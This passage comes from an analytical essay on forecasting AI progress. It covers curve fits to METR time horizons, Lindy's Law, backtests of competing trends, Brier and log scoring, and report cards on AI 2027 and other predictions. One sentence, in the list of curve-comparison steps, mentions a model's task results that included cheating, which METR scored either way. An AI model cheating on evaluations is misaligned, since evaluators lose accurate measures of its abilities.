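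They prove a theorem about a simpler version, in which capability is the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection, grows more slowly each time another component levels off, and flattens after the last. The theorem is correct, but the growth rate in this version can only fall. METR's figures suggest that growth sped up around 2024, so the simpler version can't describe that period. The two-part model can describe it because its reasoning term starts at zero and adds growth when reasoning arrives.

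Ge and colleagues measured each curve's fit by its *mean squared error*, the average of the squared gaps between the curve and the estimated horizons. Their simple sigmoid scored 27.37 and METR's exponential 339.93. If the horizons are in minutes, as they appear to be, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes. The two scores aren't comparable, so the sigmoid's lower score doesn't establish that it fits better.

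The researchers chose the sigmoid that minimised squared errors in raw time, whereas METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose one curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of 1 minute instead of METR's old estimate of 5.4, and another gives GPT-5.1 Codex Max a horizon 10% above its 173 minutes. In raw minutes, the second mistake adds about 15 times as much squared error as the first, but in logarithms the first adds about 300 times as much as the second. Raw error is therefore a poor way to judge METR's curve, because it favours curves that fit the newest models, even if they fit the earlier ones badly.

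The other scores show how misleading the comparison can be. A two-part model built from exponentials scored 2,874.67, more than eight times as bad as METR's curve. Yet that model can reproduce METR's curve almost exactly when its reasoning term is near zero, so it ought to fit at least as well by METR's standard. It scored badly because the researchers fitted it to AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks, then judged it by errors in the horizon. The two-part model with sigmoids, fitted in the same way, scored 203.69.

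Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that their models have more parameters, and that they judged every curve on the data used to fit it. They say they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. But they also conclude that the increase "is not exponential". A later version, *Position*, published as a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, replaces the question in the original title with the claim that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. Their evidence supports the claim that exponential forecasts are fragile, but not the claim in the later title.

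### What later models did to the curve

A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, which for the researchers' curve is 6 June 2025. METR's old time-horizon estimates for models released on either side of that date were 94 minutes for o3 (April) and 109 minutes for Grok 4 (July). The curve passes close to both, so it must level off at roughly 200 minutes.

METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to be above that, at 289 minutes on the same set of tasks. According to METR's log, the estimate dates from December 2025, before the preprint. However, the confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this estimate alone was not enough to rule out the curve.

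The case against it became much stronger with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. After correcting the mistake in its curve fitting, METR (2026) put this model's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. METR had changed its tasks by then, so comparing this figure directly with the old ceiling would be unfair. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives a little over five hours. Opus 4.6's horizon was still above that, at 7 hours 11 minutes, when METR left out the public tasks, on which the model did unusually well.

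The next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The central estimate is poor because only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. But even the lower end of the interval is well above the adjusted ceiling, so the simple sigmoid had failed within months.

Anyone who cites Opus 4.6 as evidence against the sigmoid should also mention that it exceeded the forecast of the original exponential, which had a seven-month doubling time. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025, that rate predicts about six and a half hours in February 2026, while a four-month doubling time predicts about ten. The error in a single measurement is too large for this to prove that growth had sped up.

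The two-part model is harder to judge. Its forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about 3 July 2026, so it was too low for Opus 4.6 too. It also predicted that reasoning would reach its inflection point in June, but by then METR's existing tasks could no longer measure the best models reliably. In November, METR still found exponential growth in some capabilities, which is evidence against a general mid-year plateau but not against a mild slowdown, because new tasks can change the estimated growth rate.

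### How long an unexplained trend should last

Scott Alexander replied to Ge and colleagues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He agrees that every exponential must end, but says we can't infer from this when it will end. He gives Ge and colleagues first place in a mock hall of fame for people who announced the end of a trend too early. Second place goes to official forecasters who predicted year after year that solar power installations would level off, and third to the UN, which kept projecting that birth rates would stop falling.

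His examples are funny and fair, but he chose them because the forecasts failed. He also describes a trend that did stop. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine to about 3,500 km/h and stayed there because nobody had enough reason to build anything faster. To learn how often predictions of a slowdown are wrong, we would need a list that also included the correct ones.

Alexander thinks forecasters should start with the process behind a trend. An epidemiologist who knows how quickly a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can estimate when cases will peak. In AI, forecasters can calculate how many data centres companies will build, but they don't know how long researchers will keep finding new methods. He says a sceptic should therefore either model what will stop the growth or start from Lindy's Law, which he also used to estimate when a new paradigm might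 arrive.

The rule comes from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random point in its life. Suppose the trend is a years old and will last T years in total. The fraction already gone, a/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For the trend to last at least t more years, T must be at least a + t, which means that the fraction is at most a/(a + t). The probability that it ends sooner is therefore

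1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t).

The probability is one half when t equals a, so the median remaining life equals the trend's present age. Alexander calls this the average, but the mean under this rule is infinite because a few trends last an extremely long time.

He dates the trend from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote. Its chance of ending within two years was then 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, as he says. But the answer depends heavily on the starting date. If the relevant trend is the faster growth that began with the first reasoning models in September 2024, it will be two and a quarter years old at the end of 2026, and its chance of ending within the following two years would be 2/(2.25 + 2), or 47%.

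The later date also fits Alexander's wording better. He says a trend's age should be counted from when it last changed shape, and METR's figures suggest that this happened around 2024. The 22% is the chance that a long run of rapid improvement ends, while the 47% is the chance that the recent, faster rate ends, after which horizons might still double every seven months. Lindy's Law therefore gives more support than Alexander suggests to a sceptic who expects the faster rate to end.

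The rule is a reasonable default for someone who knows nothing else, but forecasters usually know more, such as how much money remains to spend or how much harder a method is becoming to scale. Ge and colleagues at least offered a model, as Alexander asks sceptics to do. However, their data could not support the precise date they drew from it.

### Four curves that fit the same history

Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reached a more cautious conclusion from a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and uses the data to narrow it down. He estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks together with the ability of the models tested on them, and tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time.

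Moss's ability scale works like the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line on it means exponential growth in hours, and a line that curves upward means superexponential growth. His saturating curve levels off on this scale. All four shapes predicted results left out of the fit with nearly the same accuracy, but they gave very different dates for long horizons. The brackets in the table contain 95% *credible intervals*, ranges that have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the chosen shape is right.

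| Shape of growth in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic, which accelerates | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027–Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028–Mar 2032) |
| Power law, which can bend either way | Jan 2028 (May 2027–Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028–Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

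Moss chose 125 years because some forecasters associate a horizon of that length with fully automated coding. Going from a one-month horizon to a 125-year one takes nearly four years on the straight line and just over two on the quadratic curve. Both curves are consistent with the data Moss used, so most of the difference comes from the forecaster's choice of curve.

The intervals are also too narrow, because Moss calculated each one assuming that one shape is correct and treated METR's estimates of human task times as exact. A reader who gives all four shapes some weight should have a much wider range than any single row shows.

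He also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but he couldn't estimate that date from the data. *Think Fast* (2026) had a similar problem with a different set of horizons, measured without letting models write out their reasoning. An exponential accounted for 87% of the variation, a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a finite date, for 82%, and a straight line through the raw hours for only 46%. But the hyperbolic curve's date varied widely when the researchers resampled their data. Researchers can use data like these to rule out a curve that fits very poorly, but not to choose between two that fit well.

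A METR researcher replied to Moss that the organisation had results going back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss added the older models and found that the shapes still fitted about equally well, though none of the smooth curves closely fitted the change of pace around 2024.

The METR researcher and a statistician who works with METR also questioned Moss's claim that METR overstates horizons at 80% success roughly tenfold. Moss had argued that METR considers only tasks of typical difficulty for their length and ignores the hard ones that lower success rates. The two replied that METR fits its curve to every attempt, so the hard tasks already count. Moss accepted that he had misdescribed METR's method but kept his lower estimates.

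The statistician's own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss estimated around 5 minutes and METR estimated 42 minutes. The statistician suspected that Moss's figure was low because he had included tasks whose human completion times were only guesses. The dispute also affects forecast dates. Moss's straight-line trend reaches a one-month horizon at 80% success in February 2029 for a task of typical difficulty and in October 2030 for a task picked at random.

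### Testing curves on models they have not seen

Moss left individual results out of his fits, but a forecaster wants to know how well a curve predicts unreleased models. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested this on past data. It fitted a curve to the earliest results, predicted the later ones, then added one more result and repeated the process. Its main score was the average error on everything released in the six months after each cut-off.

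Epoch AI fitted eight curves to four measures: its capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML V2. It found an acceleration on the first three. On those, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with a jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

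It also prepared the data in four different ways and checked whether removing a single model, or a tenth of the daily data, would change which curve fit best. The main finding stayed the same, but several other accelerating curves fit almost as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

This is better evidence of an acceleration than a low error on old data, and it addresses the main weakness of Ge and colleagues' comparison. However, the curve with the split benefits from hindsight. Someone forecasting in early 2024 could not have known that reasoning models would arrive that September or that they should be fitted with a separate line.

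The test also wasn't designed to find a sigmoid, since none of the eight curves it compared was one. Six could only grow steadily or accelerate. The other two allowed separate straight lines for different groups or periods, so they could have shown a slower recent trend, but they have no ceiling either. The results show that progress had sped up by early 2026, but not that a curve that levels off would have predicted worse.

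Epoch AI did well to fit its curves to measures without a fixed maximum. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises charts that fit exponentials to percentage scores. One such curve, for GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, was at 87% on 5 March 2026 and doubling every 237 days, so it was due to pass 100% in late April. On another chart, for the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, the latest eight models were all below the exponential. The post concludes that a logistic curve would fit better and that the charts are evidence of slowing improvement.

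The first conclusion is right, but the second doesn't follow. Under the equation behind the ECI, a benchmark score follows an S-curve over time even if capability rises at a steady rate forever. Levelling off near 100% is therefore a sign that the benchmark is saturated, not necessarily that progress has slowed.

### A procedure for comparing curves

The same few steps would have prevented most of these mistakes.

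1. **Write down the curves and their parameters before the next models come out.** Include a steady exponential, one that slows to a longer doubling time, a sigmoid and an accelerating curve. Give the sigmoid a ceiling and an inflection date, so that it can fail.

2. **Fit every curve on the same scale and judge them all by the same error.** For time horizons this should normally be the logarithm, so that doubling a short horizon counts as much as doubling a long one.

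3. **Test the curves on models released after the fit.** A curve with more parameters will usually match old data better even if it is useless for prediction. If it can't beat a straight line on new models, use the line.

4. **Look at the pattern of the misses.** They should fall on both sides of the curve. If the curve were right and each miss were independent, eight models in a row would all fall below it about once in 256 tries.

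5. **Change the data and see whether the answer survives.** Leave out the newest model, start from a different year and try another success level. One commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% horizons had returned to their earlier slope after o3, although the 50% horizons had not. That may partly reflect METR's method. METR found that reasonable alternatives could lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise the 80% ones by up to 100%, which would narrow the gap.

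6. **Fix the rules for scoring and for new tasks.** METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol counted cheating as failure and its highest counted it as success, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports. The lowest is slightly below the figure for Opus 4.6 four months earlier and looks like a plateau, while the highest looks like an explosion. New tasks can also bend the curve. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising with the logarithm of human time on tasks longer than the present ones. If it rises faster than that, horizons will seem to slow even if the models improve as quickly as before.

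7. **Check a second kind of measure.** *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends comparing several independent trends, such as computing power, benchmark results and time horizons. Agreement between them is a reason for more confidence and disagreement a reason for less. None of them can predict a sudden breakthrough or plateau.

8. **Work out when the forecasts will differ by more than the error, and wait until then.** The table starts from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026. Its sigmoid begins with nearly a four-month doubling time and reaches its inflection a year later.

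| Date | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| February 2027 | 96 hours | 39 hours | 54 hours |
| February 2028 | 768 hours | 129 hours | 96 hours |
| February 2029 | 6,144 hours | 424 hours | 106 hours |

After one year, the sigmoid is within a factor of two of both exponentials, so the result from one model will hardly distinguish them. After two years, it is easy to tell that four-month doubling has ended, but still hard to tell whether growth has only slowed or is about to stop. The sigmoid and the seven-month exponential differ clearly only in the third year, when the exponential is four times as high. Measuring that difference requires a test that can measure horizons of several hundred hours.

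## How past short-run forecasts turned out

We may have to wait until 2028 or later to check today's forecasts of AI progress, but we can already check many older ones. Some forecasters gave probabilities, which we can score exactly. Others only described what they expected, and grading those takes more judgment.

### Scoring a probability

In 2022, forecasters estimated when an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's model reached that standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, experts in the field had given this outcome an 8.6% probability, and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) 2.3%.

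The *Brier score* of a forecast is

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. A perfect log score is also 0, and worse forecasts have lower, negative scores.

| | Brier score | Log score | Brier score if no AI had won gold | Log score if no AI had won gold |
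|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (2.3%) | 0.95 | −3.77 | 0.0005 | −0.02 |
| Experts (8.6%) | 0.84 | −2.45 | 0.007 | −0.09 |

Both groups did badly, since answering 50% would have earned a better Brier score, 0.25. If no AI had won gold, both would have scored very well, and the superforecasters would have scored slightly better.

Both scores reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but announces p. Her expected Brier score is

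q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right depends on what she announces, and it is smallest when p equals q. The log score also gives her the best expected result when she announces the probability she believes, but it penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. A forecaster who gave the gold medal a 0.1% probability would have a Brier score of 0.998, only slightly worse than the superforecasters' 0.95, but a log score of −6.91.

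The difference between the two groups' log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. Based on the medal alone, a reader who had trusted both groups equally would now be 79% in favor of the experts, which is too large a change to base on one event. Events with a probability of 2.3% happen about once in 43 tries. People would remember a 2.3% forecast for something that happened, but if a perfect forecaster gave 2.3% to each of 38 independent events, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of them happened.

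### A tournament from before ChatGPT

The Olympiad question came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 38 of those questions had known answers by mid-2025. Four were about AI tests, including MATH, a set of competition math problems, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts.

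| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected. If that was one surprise measured four times, the combined ratio is between 2 and 4, the same as for each question alone. The right ratio is probably somewhere in between, since a model could have learned to read long texts without learning to write proofs.

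The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, but there their optimism made them less accurate. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The AI experts may have understood AI better, or experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be correct for AI.

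Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference small enough to be chance. Members of the public did much worse, scoring about as well as a participant at the third percentile.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the present trend will continue". The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which made the rules hard to beat. For AI benchmarks, though, "nothing will change" would have been badly wrong. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat "nothing will change", but none that it beat extending the trend.

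That last result should worry anyone who claims to foresee a slowdown or an explosion, because extending the trend in a straight line takes almost no effort and has a good record. It is weaker evidence about rare turning points, since a rule that always extends the trend will miss every one of them.

Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost unrelated to their views on long-run risk. Other questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance of that at 1% and experts at 9%. The institute has since set up a panel that forecasts AI repeatedly. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

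### What worried forecasters expected of 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and followers on X. They were more doomerish than the tournament's participants. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, so the analysts weren't entirely neutral.

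The survey covered five benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems, and a score of 1 matches human experts. Cybench tests hacking skills, and OSWorld tests simple computer use. OpenAI announced o3 while people were still making their forecasts, so those who answered late had much higher starting scores for two of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
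|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good. On all five benchmarks, the median forecast was closer to the result than a forecast of no change, even when the no-change forecast started from the scores after o3. The median was too low more often than too high. Forecasters also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the result. Between 70% and 87% of the ranges did, depending on the benchmark, which is close to the intended 80%.

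Some of the accuracy is luck, though. The FrontierMath forecast started from OpenAI's own score for o3, but Epoch AI, whose tests decided the result, never measured that model above about 19%. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July. The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified may also be a smaller mistake than it looks. OpenAI's later audit implied that faulty questions might limit even a model that solved everything properly to about 84%. Epoch AI had doubted that such questions held scores down, because models had between them solved 87% of the problems.

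Forecasts of things other than benchmark scores were less accurate. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. This doesn't fully explain the error, since even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

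They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with weapons such as biological ones. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, mainly because of the low forecast for weapons. A fourth forecast, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI stopped rating that risk.

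People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no better at forecasting the five benchmarks than those who expected them later. The later group had a slightly higher average score, 0.059 against −0.014, but if the groups were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is decades away, because they doubt that the benchmarks measure the right thing. Epoch AI describes this doubt as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and the more sceptical Ege Erdil of Mechanize.

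### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* gave dates for many developments. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, checked the ones due in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that events moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall.

The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. Its revenue forecast for the leading company was slightly low, at $18 billion, while OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It also put that company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the authors now think the lead was two months at most.

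Their grade depends heavily on how they combine the predictions. Averaging by category gives 58–66%, but averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and the median of the 15 is 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Suppose those seven were exactly on pace and the other eight ran at half speed. The average prediction would then be at 73%, but if computing power were just one of five equally weighted categories, the average category would be at 60%. The authors reasonably preferred the category average, which gives the lower grade, arguing that computing power is less central to the pace of AI progress than what the systems can do.

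METR's time horizon, measured at 80% success, was growing at 104% of the pace of a central forecast from the authors' 2025 model. But the graph they had shared with readers contained an error, and horizons were growing at only 66% of the pace it showed. The 66% figure is the fairer grade for the published forecast, since readers couldn't have known about the corrected curve.

Research uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, got the lowest grade, 17%. In comments on the newsletter Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo said that he and his colleagues had overestimated how large uplift was when they published the scenario. It then rose at about the rate they expected, but from a lower starting point. The forecast was therefore more wrong about how useful AI was in early 2025 than about how quickly it was improving.

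The authors' own forecasts were also often later than the scenario's. Lifland's median date for a superhuman programmer was 2030, compared with 2027 in the scenario, so progress at 65% of the scenario's pace could still be faster than he forecast.

By August the estimated pace of progress had risen to 70–90% of the scenario's, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The figure depends on the measures and the method of averaging. It rose partly because they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Their biggest error was now in predicting how prominent an issue AI would be with the public. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, which they acknowledge had not happened.

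In November, METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed surprised the same forecasters in the other direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the estimate to mean that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7, which would put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of such a speedup below 4%. If the estimate is right, that forecast's log score is below −3.2, not much better than the superforecasters' score on the Olympiad. But METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and outsiders can't see its most important evidence, so it is too early to record the score.

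Other graders have used different measures. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the predictions for mid-2025 came true about a month late. Because the forecast was made four months ahead, that means progress ran at 80% of the predicted pace. Naam compared the scenario with tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google had given to AI. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real tasks that AI can handle by a factor of more than 100.

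| Grader | What they counted | Verdict on *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, early 2026 | Categories of prediction | 58–66% of the predicted pace |
| AI Futures Project, early 2026 | Individual predictions | 75% (mean) or 84% (median) |
| *Checking in on AI-2027* | Predictions for mid-2025 | About a month late |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | A reduced set of predictions | 70–90% |
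| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Speedup due to AI | Five months ahead |
| Naam, November 2026 | Length of real company tasks | More than 100 times too long |

Naam's comparison isn't quite a fair grade of *AI 2027*'s forecast, because *AI 2027* used METR's scale and, as he acknowledges, predicted that real work would be harder. But it is a good reason not to treat METR's hours as hours of office work. For tasks that are easy to check, forecasts have been too low instead. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher had expected time horizons on such programming tasks to be about four times as long as METR's, but they now seem to be about 20 times as long. A forecaster could have greatly overestimated AI progress on ordinary office tasks and greatly underestimated it on easily checked ones in the same year.

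In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi says he thinks many people who changed their forecasts in November were reacting to evidence they should have acted on months earlier. He still puts the chance that an AI fully automates AI research in 2027 below 50%, while Lifland and colleagues now consider it likely if nobody deliberately slows down.

### Counting hits

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* also predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its eight main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one as clearly wrong. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade away. The scorecard lists the evidence that would change each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to shift the criteria later.

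The annual State of AI Report has a longer record, having graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts from 2018 to 2025. It counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. We can't tell from that rate how skilful the forecasters were, because it also depends on how likely the events were. A rate of 48% would be remarkable if each event had a one in ten chance, but poor if each was nearly certain. To judge skill, we would also need probabilities for the forecasts, or at least the results of a simple prediction rule for comparison.

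### Predictions that progress would stall

People who predict a stall have rarely put numbers on it, so their record is harder to grade. In late 2024, disappointing results from larger pre-training runs led many people to say that AI had hit a wall. If they meant that AI systems would stop improving, they were wrong, because during 2025 the best score on Cybench more than doubled and the best score on OSWorld almost tripled.

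If they meant only that larger pre-training runs no longer brought the gains they used to, the claim was barely tested in 2025. The AI Futures Project estimates, with wide uncertainty, that no leading company trained a model that year on substantially more compute than OpenAI had used for GPT-4.5, released in February. Developers improved their models in other ways instead, as we might expect if larger runs had become a poor investment. So the narrow claim may well have been right, even though it was a poor forecast of overall progress.

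The reaction to GPT-5 in August 2025 was partly right, because progress was behind *AI 2027* by its authors' own account. But David Sacks was premature in declaring the doomer narratives wrong. The scenario put its intelligence explosion in 2027, so a disappointing model in 2025 made that less likely but could not rule it out. GPT-5 also did not mark the start of a plateau. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that AI programming agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than its authors had expected.

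Gary Marcus has done better when arguing against a specific date. He challenged Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, and few people would say that it was. Marcus's low count of the tasks AI has completed so far in his wager with Miles Brundage is also plausible, but he was judging his own bet. That wager and his forecasts for 2029 are still open. His dated predictions have held up reasonably well so far, but most of them are about AI falling short of human ability, which could happen even if AI improves very quickly.

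The most detailed forecast of a stall is Taylor Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027*. Lunt thinks LLMs are good at "shallow" thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, but bad at the unconscious search for new connections that produces clever jokes and scientific ideas. His predictions are for the end of 2027, so the verdicts below are provisional.

| Prediction | Position in late November 2026 |
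|---|---|
| People broadly acknowledge that LLMs are reaching a plateau | Failing |
| AI generates no important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident" | In doubt, given AI's results in mathematics |
| AI does not meaningfully improve itself | In doubt, and "meaningfully" has no definition |
| AI does not substantially speed up software projects | Disputed |
| AI does not fully automate AI research | Holding |
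| AI works much longer without supervision, especially on simple, well-specified tasks | Already correct |

The disagreement about software is partly about which evidence to trust. Lunt expects AI to raise his own programming productivity by less than 25%. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that measured speedups of 4–20%, which fits his prediction. But METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees reported that AI made their coding about four times as fast on average, but they may well have exaggerated the benefits of their employer's product.

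Lunt gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him. Counting his correct predictions would also be misleading, because most of his predictions depend on LLMs reaching a plateau. If they do, a dozen of his predictions will come true together, which is closer to one success than to twelve. The four AI surprises in the 2022 tournament were similarly closer to one failure than to four.

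Some of Lunt's predictions also fit the other side's forecasts. In August 2026, Lifland gave January 2030 as his median date for an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. If AI research still needs people at the end of 2027, that will barely favor Lunt's forecast over Lifland's August forecast, though it will count against Lifland's November forecast.

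Lunt's clearest disagreement with *AI 2027* is about video games. In the scenario, people use AI to make games of 2025 quality in a month by July 2027. Lunt says this will not happen. Outsiders can check this without private company data, once they agree on what a game of 2025 quality is.

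## What short-run accuracy says about long-run forecasts

If someone correctly predicted the AI benchmark scores of 2025, we have some reason to trust their forecasts for 2027. It is much less clear that we have any reason to trust their forecasts for 2055, because short-run and long-run forecasts can depend on different beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute asks how much we should trust people's forecasts for 2100 if they turn out to be right about AI in 2030, but leaves the question open.

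### Accuracy and worry in the 2022 tournament

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people about the near future and about 2100, so it could check whether the more accurate forecasters were more or less worried. It compared participants' scores on the 38 questions with known answers to their forecasts of long-run risks. The institute reported that the correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant.

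This doesn't show that skill and belief are unrelated, because the test could easily have missed a link. The tournament's groups scored almost alike, and when people are about equally skilled, most of the difference between their scores is luck. Luck weakens any correlation that exists:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that comes from skill).

Suppose skill accounts for 10% of the variation. A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as about 0.16. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so even a correlation that strong would have been hard to detect.

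Only four of the 38 questions were about AI tests, and those four largely tested whether participants foresaw the same surprise. A participant could score well by being right about hydrogen prices and carbon capture, so a good score is little evidence of good judgement about AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the tournament participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. The researchers suggest that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when they don't risk being embarrassed soon by a wrong forecast.

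The extreme long-range forecasts could also be honest. Someone who expects several ordinary years and then a sudden change, as Eliezer Yudkowsky did in his dispute with Paul Christiano, would make moderate short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. The mistake about other people's opinions is harder to excuse because it concerned the present.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the result. Eleven of the participants were sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation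 that funded the project, recommended many of the worried participants.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs every two weeks, where each had to summarise the other's views. They all estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

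| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

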